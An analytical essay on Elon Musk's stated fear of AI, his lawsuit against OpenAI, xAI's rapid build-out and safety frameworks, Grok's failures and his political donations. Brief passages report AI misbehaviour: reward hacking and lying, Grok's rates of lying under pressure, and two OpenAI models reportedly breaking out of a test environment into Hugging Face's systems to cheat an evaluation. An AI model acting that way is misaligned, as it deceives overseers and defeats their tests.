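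Musk gave his best reply under oath that April, when he compared advanced AI to a very smart child whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can instill values such as honesty and integrity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel much the same in February, saying it would be "foolish to assume" that people could control something vastly more intelligent, but that they could try to give it the right values. If an AI keeps its values after people lose control of it, it could matter a great deal who instilled them, and Landymore's objection fails logically. Musk doesn't seem to have offered this reply to the Cursor staff. *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手* (董), a fuller Chinese summary of the same report, goes straight from the loss of control to the need to get there first.

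The reply holds only if the values also survive further training, including any that the AI does on itself, and the first builder has a lasting lead. If five companies reach superintelligence within a few months of each other, no single company's values will settle the outcome.

Racing also adds risk. Suppose xAI has a probability *q* of winning, and a good outcome is *g* percentage points more likely if it does. Suppose also that one more competitor makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d* points whoever wins. Then xAI improves the odds only if *q* × *g* is greater than *d*. For example, if *q* is 10% and *g* is 20, xAI adds 2 points, and it does net harm if the extra haste takes away more than that. Musk's remarks about being behind imply that *q* was not large.

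Some of Grok's values may come from OpenAI rather than xAI, though Musk says he is trying to prevent OpenAI's influence. SFist (2026) reports that Musk seemed to admit under cross-examination that xAI had distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, which means training it on their output.

### The people he doesn't trust

Musk's distrust began with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. If that is accurate, Musk had a good reason to want someone other than Google to build AI.

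The list of people he distrusts has changed since then. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, reported his worry that Microsoft controlled OpenAI more than OpenAI's leaders realized. In February 2026 he joked to Patel that Anthropic would turn out "misanthropic", on the theory that the most ironic outcome is the most likely. By August he was praising Anthropic to Cursor's staff. If he is comfortable with the company he considers the leader, he has less reason to overtake it and could help it stay ahead of the companies he fears. He might answer that companies can go bad, as he thinks OpenAI did, but xAI could too.

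Musk has also set a standard for trustworthy AI builders that his own company doesn't meet. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury AI's builders should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him why he hadn't started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they ..." he answered. His answer explains his anger but not why xAI had to seek profits. He could have said that a nonprofit can't raise enough money to compete, which is probably true but is also OpenAI's defense.

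Musk's disagreement with Page has also narrowed. He told Patel that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, that consciousness was what mattered, and that nearly all future intelligence would be artificial. He still calls himself "very pro-human" and wants people to be "along for the ride". The blogger thezvi did not quite call him a successionist, someone content for AI to replace humanity, but thought he would not be very upset if that happened.

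### What he means by "truth-seeking"

Musk bases his safety theory on xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe. He told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It also can't understand the universe if it is deluded, so it has to be "rigorously truth-seeking". By this he means that it should start from consistent axioms that are as close to true as possible, and hold each conclusion with the confidence that the axioms justify. Musk argued that a curious AI would want to see what becomes of humanity. He said that Mars is "kind of boring" because it is a bunch of rocks, and that wiping people out would gain an AI a few more identical robots while destroying everything it might have learned from humans.

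Musk also thinks developers can drive an AI insane by making it say things it doesn't believe. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was told to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. This theory connects the two Musks that Axios described in 2024, the one who feared superintelligence and the one who hated "woke" AI, because he sees political correctness as one possible cause of the catastrophe.

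Some of this is sensible. A developer who trains a model to hide its conclusions is training it to deceive, which is among the things safety researchers fear most. But a system with very accurate beliefs can still lie about them. Patel raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. A future AI might design a rocket engine that no human could check, and lie about it while getting the physics right. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier". A test firing would show whether the engine works, but not what else the AI was trying to do.

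When Patel asked how xAI would solve this, Musk said that engineers needed "debuggers" to trace a mistaken or deceptive thought to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. This plan is more conventional and would be just as useful to a company whose AI had a different mission.

True beliefs don't guarantee good aims either. Patel mentioned the physicists who did excellent work under Hitler and Stalin. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system do physics within it, and that the Nazis had nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun for preferring the moon to weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but he was also an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners built his missiles, so his case supports Patel's point better than Musk's. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended in 2014, argues more generally that almost any level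 of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The weakest part of Musk's argument is the idea that an AI would find people too interesting to kill. Patel pointed out that an AI could turn the Earth into something more interesting than humans, such as a million varieties of robot. thezvi adds that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could settle the question most easily by ending humanity. Musk noted that people have set aside protected zones for chimpanzees, but scientists are also curious about mice, and that curiosity hasn't protected the mice.

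Musk doesn't claim certainty. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying is better than not trying. That is reasonable, but his argument for racing holds only if truth-seeking works better than whatever Google or Anthropic would do, and by enough to make up for the extra haste.

### The founding emails

Musk's early emails to OpenAI's founders mostly match what he was saying in public. In February 2016 he wrote to co-founder Greg Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He wrote this before any lawsuit, so it wasn't meant for a court. But he was also urging Brockman to spend whatever it took to hire the best people, and alarm helped make that case. The email is evidence of both fear of AI and rivalry with Google, and I doubt anyone could separate the two, because the AI he feared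 was Google's.

The emails fit less well with his later account of what OpenAI was for. He testified that he wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit". But in November 2015, before the launch, he told Altman it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary for-profit company). Two months later the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". These emails suggest that profit and secrecy weren't what he mainly objected to. They don't cast doubt on his fear of AI, since secrecy makes sense to someone who thinks a technology is dangerous.

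The clearest evidence that Musk wanted control comes from 2017, when OpenAI's founders realized they would need billions of dollars for computing and discussed a for-profit company. In an email covered by Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails*, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that this would change quickly. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that he also demanded majority ownership, said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The post is OpenAI's account of its opponent in a lawsuit, and it cites no document for the remark about his children.

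Sutskever and Brockman objected that September, writing that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They agreed with him that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship, but concluded that they shouldn't build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. OpenAI says he later tried to merge it into Tesla.

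This episode is better evidence of his motives than the rest of the correspondence because safety and control conflicted. If he had feared only that one person might end up in charge of AGI, he should have welcomed a check on himself. A defender could say that he thought a company with divided leadership would lose to Google. He may have believed that, but anyone who wanted control would give the same reason.

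An email Musk sent in December 2018, ten months after he left OpenAI's board, supports the more charitable reading of his motives. He wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change, that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands, and that he hoped he was wrong. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he added (Fortune, 2024). He had little to gain from OpenAI by then, although he was planning to pursue AGI at Tesla.

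### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking their promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called Musk's emails "highly suggestive" but thought it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She also saw evidence that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself. Newsday reports that she later sent the case to trial, partly because of a 2017 diary in which Brockman mused about becoming a billionaire.

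The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. On his first day on the stand, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered both sides to stop discussing AI's dangers to humanity. She told Musk's lawyers that, "despite these risks", their client was building a company in the same field, and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

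According to Axios, Savitt suggested that Musk's fear of AI grew whenever someone else was in charge, and that Musk had wanted to profit from AGI at least as much as the people he was suing. Savitt didn't argue that the fear was fake. When Musk said that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, Savitt asked if anyone else had ever described the meeting that way. Savitt also asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests, and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Musk may have been joking, but if he wasn't, he knew surprisingly little about how a company he calls unsafe tests its products.

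On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury decided only that he had missed a three-year deadline, not whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal, and the judge warned that this would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, the Miami Herald reported.

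The outcome doesn't vindicate Altman, and it offers little evidence about Musk's motives apart from the timing of his lawsuit. The finding implies that Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong by about 2021. He sued three years later, when ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had a competing company. That fits OpenAI's claim that he sued to help xAI, but people also delay lawsuits for other reasons, and the finding doesn't establish that he actually knew by then.

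### What the exhibits can show about motive

Lawyers chose most of these documents to win a case. One of Musk's filings, for instance, quoted him as insisting in a 2017 call that OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published longer notes of the call, which change the meaning. In them, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something", and added that they must "not lose moral high ground". But OpenAI also chose which pages to release from the journal of Brockman, a defendant. One of the published extracts has a gap in the middle, though it also includes Brockman's admission that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, which does not help OpenAI's case.

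An authentic email proves what its author wrote that day, but a selection of emails can't show how often he thought that way or which of his reasons mattered most. Musk's testimony is limited for a different reason, because he gave it nine to eleven years after the events, with a great deal of money at stake. Statements people made against their own interests, and claims the other side didn't contest, are more useful evidence. OpenAI had thousands of pages of Musk's private messages and a strong reason to show that he never really feared AI, but its lawyer chose not to argue that. I think this is good evidence that his fear was real, at least in those years.

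The evidence that Musk wanted control is as good as the evidence that he feared AI, and the two motives don't conflict. If he believes that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and that his own are the right ones, seeking control is how he acts on the fear. An email in which he gave up power for the sake of safety would have helped his lawyers, but the closest thing among the well-known exhibits is his promise that his initial control would change quickly. A fear like this gives him a reason to build faster and to want limits on his rivals. It gives him much less reason to support rules that would also bind xAI, yet he backed SB 1047.

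## How xAI has raced and what it has done about safety

Musk incorporated xAI on March 9, 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought roughly 10,000 graphics processors for an AI project. He announced the company on July 12, more than two months before the pause he had asked for would have ended. None of this broke the letter's terms, but he was already preparing to compete with other AI developers when he asked them to pause.

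The new company showed some concern for safety. Pastis reported at the time that its website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. The center's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047. Musk also set xAI up as a benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. CNBC later found that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission.

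### Catching up

xAI caught up mainly by building data centers faster than anyone else. It took over an empty factory in Memphis and, by its own account, had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 122 days. It then doubled the number in another 92. Jensen Huang, whose company sold xAI the chips, said a project like that would normally take about four years.

One of xAI's shortcuts was to park gas turbines next to the building rather than wait for grid power. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, when xAI had no air permit for any of them. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county gave it a permit for 15 that July, about a year after training began. In January 2026 Musk announced that a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had become the world's first training cluster to use a gigawatt of power. The research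 group Epoch AI doubted this because satellite images showed too little cooling equipment.

Musk combined xAI with his other companies as it grew. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, valuing it at $250 billion, and added Cursor for $60 billion in August. The AI unit was renamed SpaceXAI on July 6. Musk later agreed, in reply to a user on X, to rename it SpaceXSI, but set no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). In 2017 he had told the governors that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down alone. By that argument, SpaceX would face the same pressure, since it went public in June 2026.

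The spending briefly put xAI ahead. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on its index of AI benchmarks, against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it the next month. Grok 4.1 led LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, for about a day that November before Google released Gemini 3. By the summer of 2026, as Musk admitted, xAI was behind again.

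### What xAI has promised about safety

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025. Each policy was to define which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025), which excluded Grok 3, released that month. xAI said it would update the policy within three months but took six.

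In its finished framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical condition for release under each. For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Filters would scan conversations for steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around export controls or making a virus more transmissible, and block them. For cyberattacks, xAI used no such filter and relied on training the model to refuse, because outside testers had found Grok weaker than a human professional at hacking.

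A 5 percent answer rate is low for a single question, but repeated attempts raise the odds. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better-than-even chance of an answer. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that catches a topic once will probably catch it again, and xAI can ban the account, but attackers also learn which phrasings work.

The condition for loss of control was much looser. It used MASK, a test that measures a model's beliefs with neutral questions, then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. xAI could release a Grok model if it lied less than half the time. By xAI's figures, Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time and the newer Grok 4.1 lied 49 percent of the time in its reasoning mode, so both passed. In the test's original results, published in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less than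 30 percent of the time.

Honesty is a strange choice as the only measure of whether people might lose control of an AI, because a model could pass MASK and still be able to copy itself to other computers. The choice fits Musk's theory that a truth-seeking AI will be safe. But if honesty is what keeps superintelligence from killing people, xAI isn't following that theory when it accepts a 49 percent rate of lying under pressure.

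xAI has revised the framework twice since. On December 30, 2025, two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect, xAI (2025) declared that the framework complied with it. This law is the milder successor to SB 1047. The company had been using its own definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and now adopted the law's, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. It kept both release conditions and repeated a promise from August to add more.

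Six months later, in the version of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) removed its numerical thresholds, stopped naming the tests it uses, and dropped the section on what it might publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section that sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. xAI also mentions risk tiers but doesn't give numbers for any of them.

Some of the new language is stronger, however. xAI now requires safety evaluations before public release, promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and commits to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also lists manipulation as a risk and no longer plays down hacking. But outsiders can't easily check whether xAI has found a risk "acceptable", whereas they could have checked the old conditions against its published scores.

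Vague policies are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on plans to find unforeseen dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies including xAI, lists capability thresholds first among the elements. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add protections. xAI stood out because its two numbers instead limited how often a model misbehaved, however capable it was.

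### Grok 4 and the missing report

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and called it the world's most intelligent model. It published no safety report. Without such a report, often called a system card or model card, outsiders have few ways to know whether a developer tested its model at all. Anthropic had released one of about 120 pages with Claude Opus 4 that May, along with stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

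Researchers at rival labs publicly criticized xAI's handling of safety. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called it "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. But other labs had also fallen short. Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late that spring, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Hendrycks replied to the criticism that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not release the results at the time.

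xAI published the model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the framework. The card lists a score of about 60 percent for Grok 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with an average of about 22 percent for expert virologists. Answering such questions isn't the same as being able to make a weapon, but results like this led Anthropic to add protections before a launch. xAI has published model cards for later models, including Grok 4.1 on the day it came out, so the criticism or the new framework may have had some effect.

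Independent graders have put xAI well behind the leading labs. In July 2025, before xAI had finished its framework, the French nonprofit SaferAI gave xAI 18 percent for risk management, against 35 for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta and 20 for Google DeepMind. The framework was in place when the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index that December. Eight outside experts graded companies on 35 indicators, using company documents, survey answers and comparisons like the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which sets xAI's August framework beside its rivals' and the EU's code. xAI got a D, as it had in the summer. Meta also got a D, Google DeepMind got a C, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+.

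Both gradings reward disclosure, so a careful company that published little would score badly. No company did well on preparing for superintelligence. Still, the institute published the pause letter and once received funding from Musk, so it had no obvious reason to mark him down.

### When Grok went wrong

Grok's first notorious failure came on May 14, 2025, when it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's prompts, which OpenAI did not do for its own models.

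On July 8, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had published Grok's prompt, so outsiders could see a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI apologized and said that for 16 hours an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Musk thought the model had been too eager to please. That same week, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions, which is hard to reconcile with seeking the truth. The damage to the business was small. Within a week, the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

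Grok's sexualized images did far more harm. xAI had sold an image generator with a "spicy" mode since August 2025, and at the end of December X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

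xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images wherever they are illegal, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters tried it in the following weeks with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling Grok that the people had not consented, and it complied most of the time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. The rivals' filters weren't perfect, since Wired had found people trading tips in December for putting women in bikinis with Gemini and ChatGPT. But those companies were trying to prevent what xAI had offered as a feature.

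Grok's failures show that xAI has poor control over its product, and a company that can't keep its chatbot from praising Hitler gives little reason to trust it with something smarter. Musk's critics sometimes treat this record as conclusive, as when Landymore cites Grok as proof that Musk's temperament is unsuited to responsible AI development. But the failures are weaker evidence of how Musk views extinction risk, because someone could consider deepfakes a minor problem, or think filters amount to censorship, and still be terrified of superintelligence.

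In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Judged only by the risk of losing control of an AI, this was the most alarming incident of that summer. It was worse than any known accident at xAI, but OpenAI told the public about it. OpenAI had also shown the government what GPT-5.6 Sol could do before launching it. Anthropic had at first refused to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

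### Which rules xAI accepts

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for makers of large AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and Meta signed none. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which deals with weapons and loss of control, and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. This is roughly what one would expect from an owner who cares about catastrophes and dislikes other regulation. xAI built its June 2026 framework around the safety chapter.

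xAI's December framework also cited the practices of the Frontier Model Forum as a standard it followed, although the company still had not joined the Forum by July 2026.

xAI has challenged three state AI laws in court. The first was California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would expose trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to halt enforcement in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting more transparency, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

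xAI next challenged a Colorado law that required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that help decide matters like mortgages, school admissions and hiring. It sued on April 9, 2026, on free-speech and equal-protection grounds. Fifteen days later the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law was unconstitutional because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. One of its officials complained of "woke DEI ideology" and another of barriers to winning the AI race, so the case appealed to both the culture warriors and the accelerationists in Trump's coalition.

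Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law until the court ruled on an injunction, after xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a delay. On May 14 the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked. xAI therefore got much of what it wanted without winning a ruling, though it can't take all the credit, because Governor Jared Polis had already supported Republican efforts to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

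In the third case, which concerned the images, xAI sued Minnesota on July 27, 2026, five days before the country's first ban on "nudification" tools took effect. The law set penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI accepted that the state could forbid fake nudes of people who hadn't consented, but argued that the law also covered images made with consent and didn't protect companies that tried in good faith to prevent abuse. Masnick (2026), a critic of Musk, agreed that legislators had drafted the law badly. *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US 'nudify' ban* (Stan, 2026) points out that xAI was also defending a class action over child abuse images made with Grok.

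The Justice Department was more cautious this time. On August 18 it filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether to block the law, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months to sue and did not discuss whether it was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

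None of these laws is about catastrophic risk, and xAI sued over California's data law in the same month it announced that it was complying with the state's frontier safety law. The lawsuits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047, because someone can consistently want rules against extinction and no others. But they are some evidence for the policy version of the capture claim. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the first case the Justice Department joined was one that xAI had already brought.

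### The late entrant's defense

Musk's defenders can say that xAI had to catch up before it could influence anyone. OpenAI and Google were years ahead, and a cautious company with a weak model would have had no say in how they behaved. On this view, xAI had to skip paperwork and run turbines without permits to join the leading labs, and it would be more cautious later.

This is plausible for the rush to build data centers but less so for the safety record, because most of what xAI skipped was cheap. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company was spending about $1 billion a month. A safety report on tests it says it had already run would have cost almost nothing by comparison. Anthropic published a detailed safety policy in September 2023, when it was much smaller than Google and still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

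xAI also launched Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, when the model led a major independent index, so waiting to catch up doesn't explain the omission. Musk didn't need a frontier lab to reach governments either, since he had already warned Obama, the governors and the Senate about AI without one. Owning a lab may have given him more influence over his rivals, though, and his 2026 plan for labs to test one another's models depends on having one.

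Musk's beliefs are difficult to infer from any of this. He ran several other companies, and staff may have neglected things without his knowledge. But he took a close interest in how Grok talked. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship, and another called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and didn't need a powerless department. The sources were anonymous and, as former employees, may have had grievances, but the published record is consistent with what they described.

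xAI's speed is weak evidence of what Musk believes, because competition would push an owner to build quickly whether or not he feared AI. Its approach to precautions that take little money or effort is better evidence. An owner who thought his product had even a 10 percent chance of contributing to human extinction would presumably want to know how often it lied, and would want a limit well below 50 percent. xAI accepted a 50 percent limit, which suggests either that Musk's fear had little effect on how the company worked or that he did not think Grok was yet capable enough to pose the danger he feared. The second explanation was reasonable in 2023, but it became harder to defend once he was telling investors that superintelligence was close.

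## What Musk's campaign money bought and whether any of it concerned AI

Musk has given American political groups close to $800 million since the start of 2024, nearly all of it to elect Republicans. That is about ten times what the super PACs devoted to AI spent on the 2026 midterms. No public record shows that he used any of his money to reward or punish a candidate for their position on AI.

### How America PAC worked in 2024

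Musk founded America PAC in the summer of 2024 with several other technology investors, including Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. It raised about $263 million by the end of the year, and 91 percent of its declared contributions came from Musk. He had told friends that he wanted to keep his support for Trump quiet, so some of them donated first. He waited until July to donate, so his own contributions didn't appear in public filings until October.

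Americans may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election ($3,500 in the midterms, according to Cameron's *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, 2026). That limit doesn't apply to super PACs as long as they don't coordinate their spending with the candidate. In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided that working with a campaign on door-knocking did not count as forbidden coordination. Trump's campaign could therefore hand much of its swing-state canvassing to America PAC, which hired contractors to visit people who liked Trump but didn't reliably vote.

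Paying someone to register or vote is a federal crime, so America PAC instead paid people to find signers for a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments. Only registered voters in swing states could sign. The PAC offered $47 for each referral and later $100, and Musk promised to give a signer $1 million every day until the election. Signers had to leave their contact details, which gave the PAC a list of voters to pursue. Rick Hasen, an election law professor, called the giveaway "clearly illegal" because of the registration requirement, and the Justice Department warned the PAC that it might be breaking the law. Philadelphia's district attorney sued, calling the giveaway an illegal lottery. Musk's lawyers answered that the PAC didn't choose the winners by chance, although Musk had said it would, and a judge let the giveaway continue.

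Nobody knows how many votes Musk's money won. *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the PAC claimed to have knocked on more than 10 million doors, and that Trump's adviser James Blair called it "an essential partner". But The Guardian reported that the PAC's own data flagged 20 to 25 percent of the knocks in Arizona and Nevada as possibly fake.

As a rough estimate, the 10 million knocks may have produced 50,000 extra votes, in seven states that Trump won by a combined 760,000. This assumes that a fifth of the knocks were fake, that a quarter of the real ones reached someone, and that each conversation made that person 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote, which is about what field experiments on canvassing have found. The estimate leaves out mail and online advertising, but the true number would have to be far higher for Musk to have decided the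 election. The seven swing states also moved less toward Trump from 2020 than the country as a whole did, by about 3.5 points on average compared with about 6. That isn't conclusive, since Kamala Harris also campaigned hardest in those states. During his quarrel with Trump in June 2025, Musk posted that "without me, Trump would have lost the election".

America PAC did not campaign on AI. The causes listed on its website were secure borders, sensible spending, safe cities, a fair justice system, free speech and self-protection. Musk also gave $20.5 million to a group named after the late Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, which ran ads to reassure voters about Trump and abortion.

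### The pledge to stop and the America Party

The next big race Musk spent money on, the spring 2025 election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, was plainly connected to Tesla, which was suing the state for permission to open dealerships there. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the race, and their candidate lost by ten points.

That May, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending because "I think I've done enough", according to *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) quotes him as adding that he would spend again if he saw a reason to.

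On July 5, 2025, after falling out with Trump over the budget bill, Musk announced a new party, the America Party. He suggested that it might contest two or three Senate seats and eight to ten House districts, enough to hold the deciding votes in a closely divided Congress. His main complaint was government debt. The closest the party came to an AI policy was a platform proposed by a user on X, which included accelerating to win in AI and cutting regulation across the board. Musk replied, "Yeah!" A one-word reply is weak evidence, but he gave it when he was free of both parties and could have asked for any AI policy he liked.

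The America Party "went nowhere fast", as Novak (2026) puts it in *Elon Musk Is Firing Up the Vote-Buying Machine Again*. Musk had never fully stopped funding the Republicans. Eight days before he announced the new party, he had given $5 million each to Trump's super PAC and to the main Republican super PACs for the House and the Senate. By May 2026 he had spent $85 million on the midterms, and in July he revived America PAC.

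### Half a billion dollars for the midterms

Musk kept a lower profile in 2026 than in 2024. He gave partly through a trust and a nonprofit called United States of America Inc., according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026). America PAC first spent about $800,000, mostly on races in Texas and Maine, CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending* reported in September. On October 12, most of the public learned how much Musk was giving. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press story, counted more than $276 million since July, including $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, and $76 million to America PAC.

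That count relied on figures that America PAC's spokesman confirmed shortly before a filing deadline, and the filings showed much more. The New York Times went through federal, state and tax records and reached $474 million since January 2025. Stanciuc gives the breakdown:

| Recipient | Musk's disclosed donations |
|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million |
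| Congressional Leadership Fund (House Republicans) | $30 million |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | $44 million |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | $16 million |

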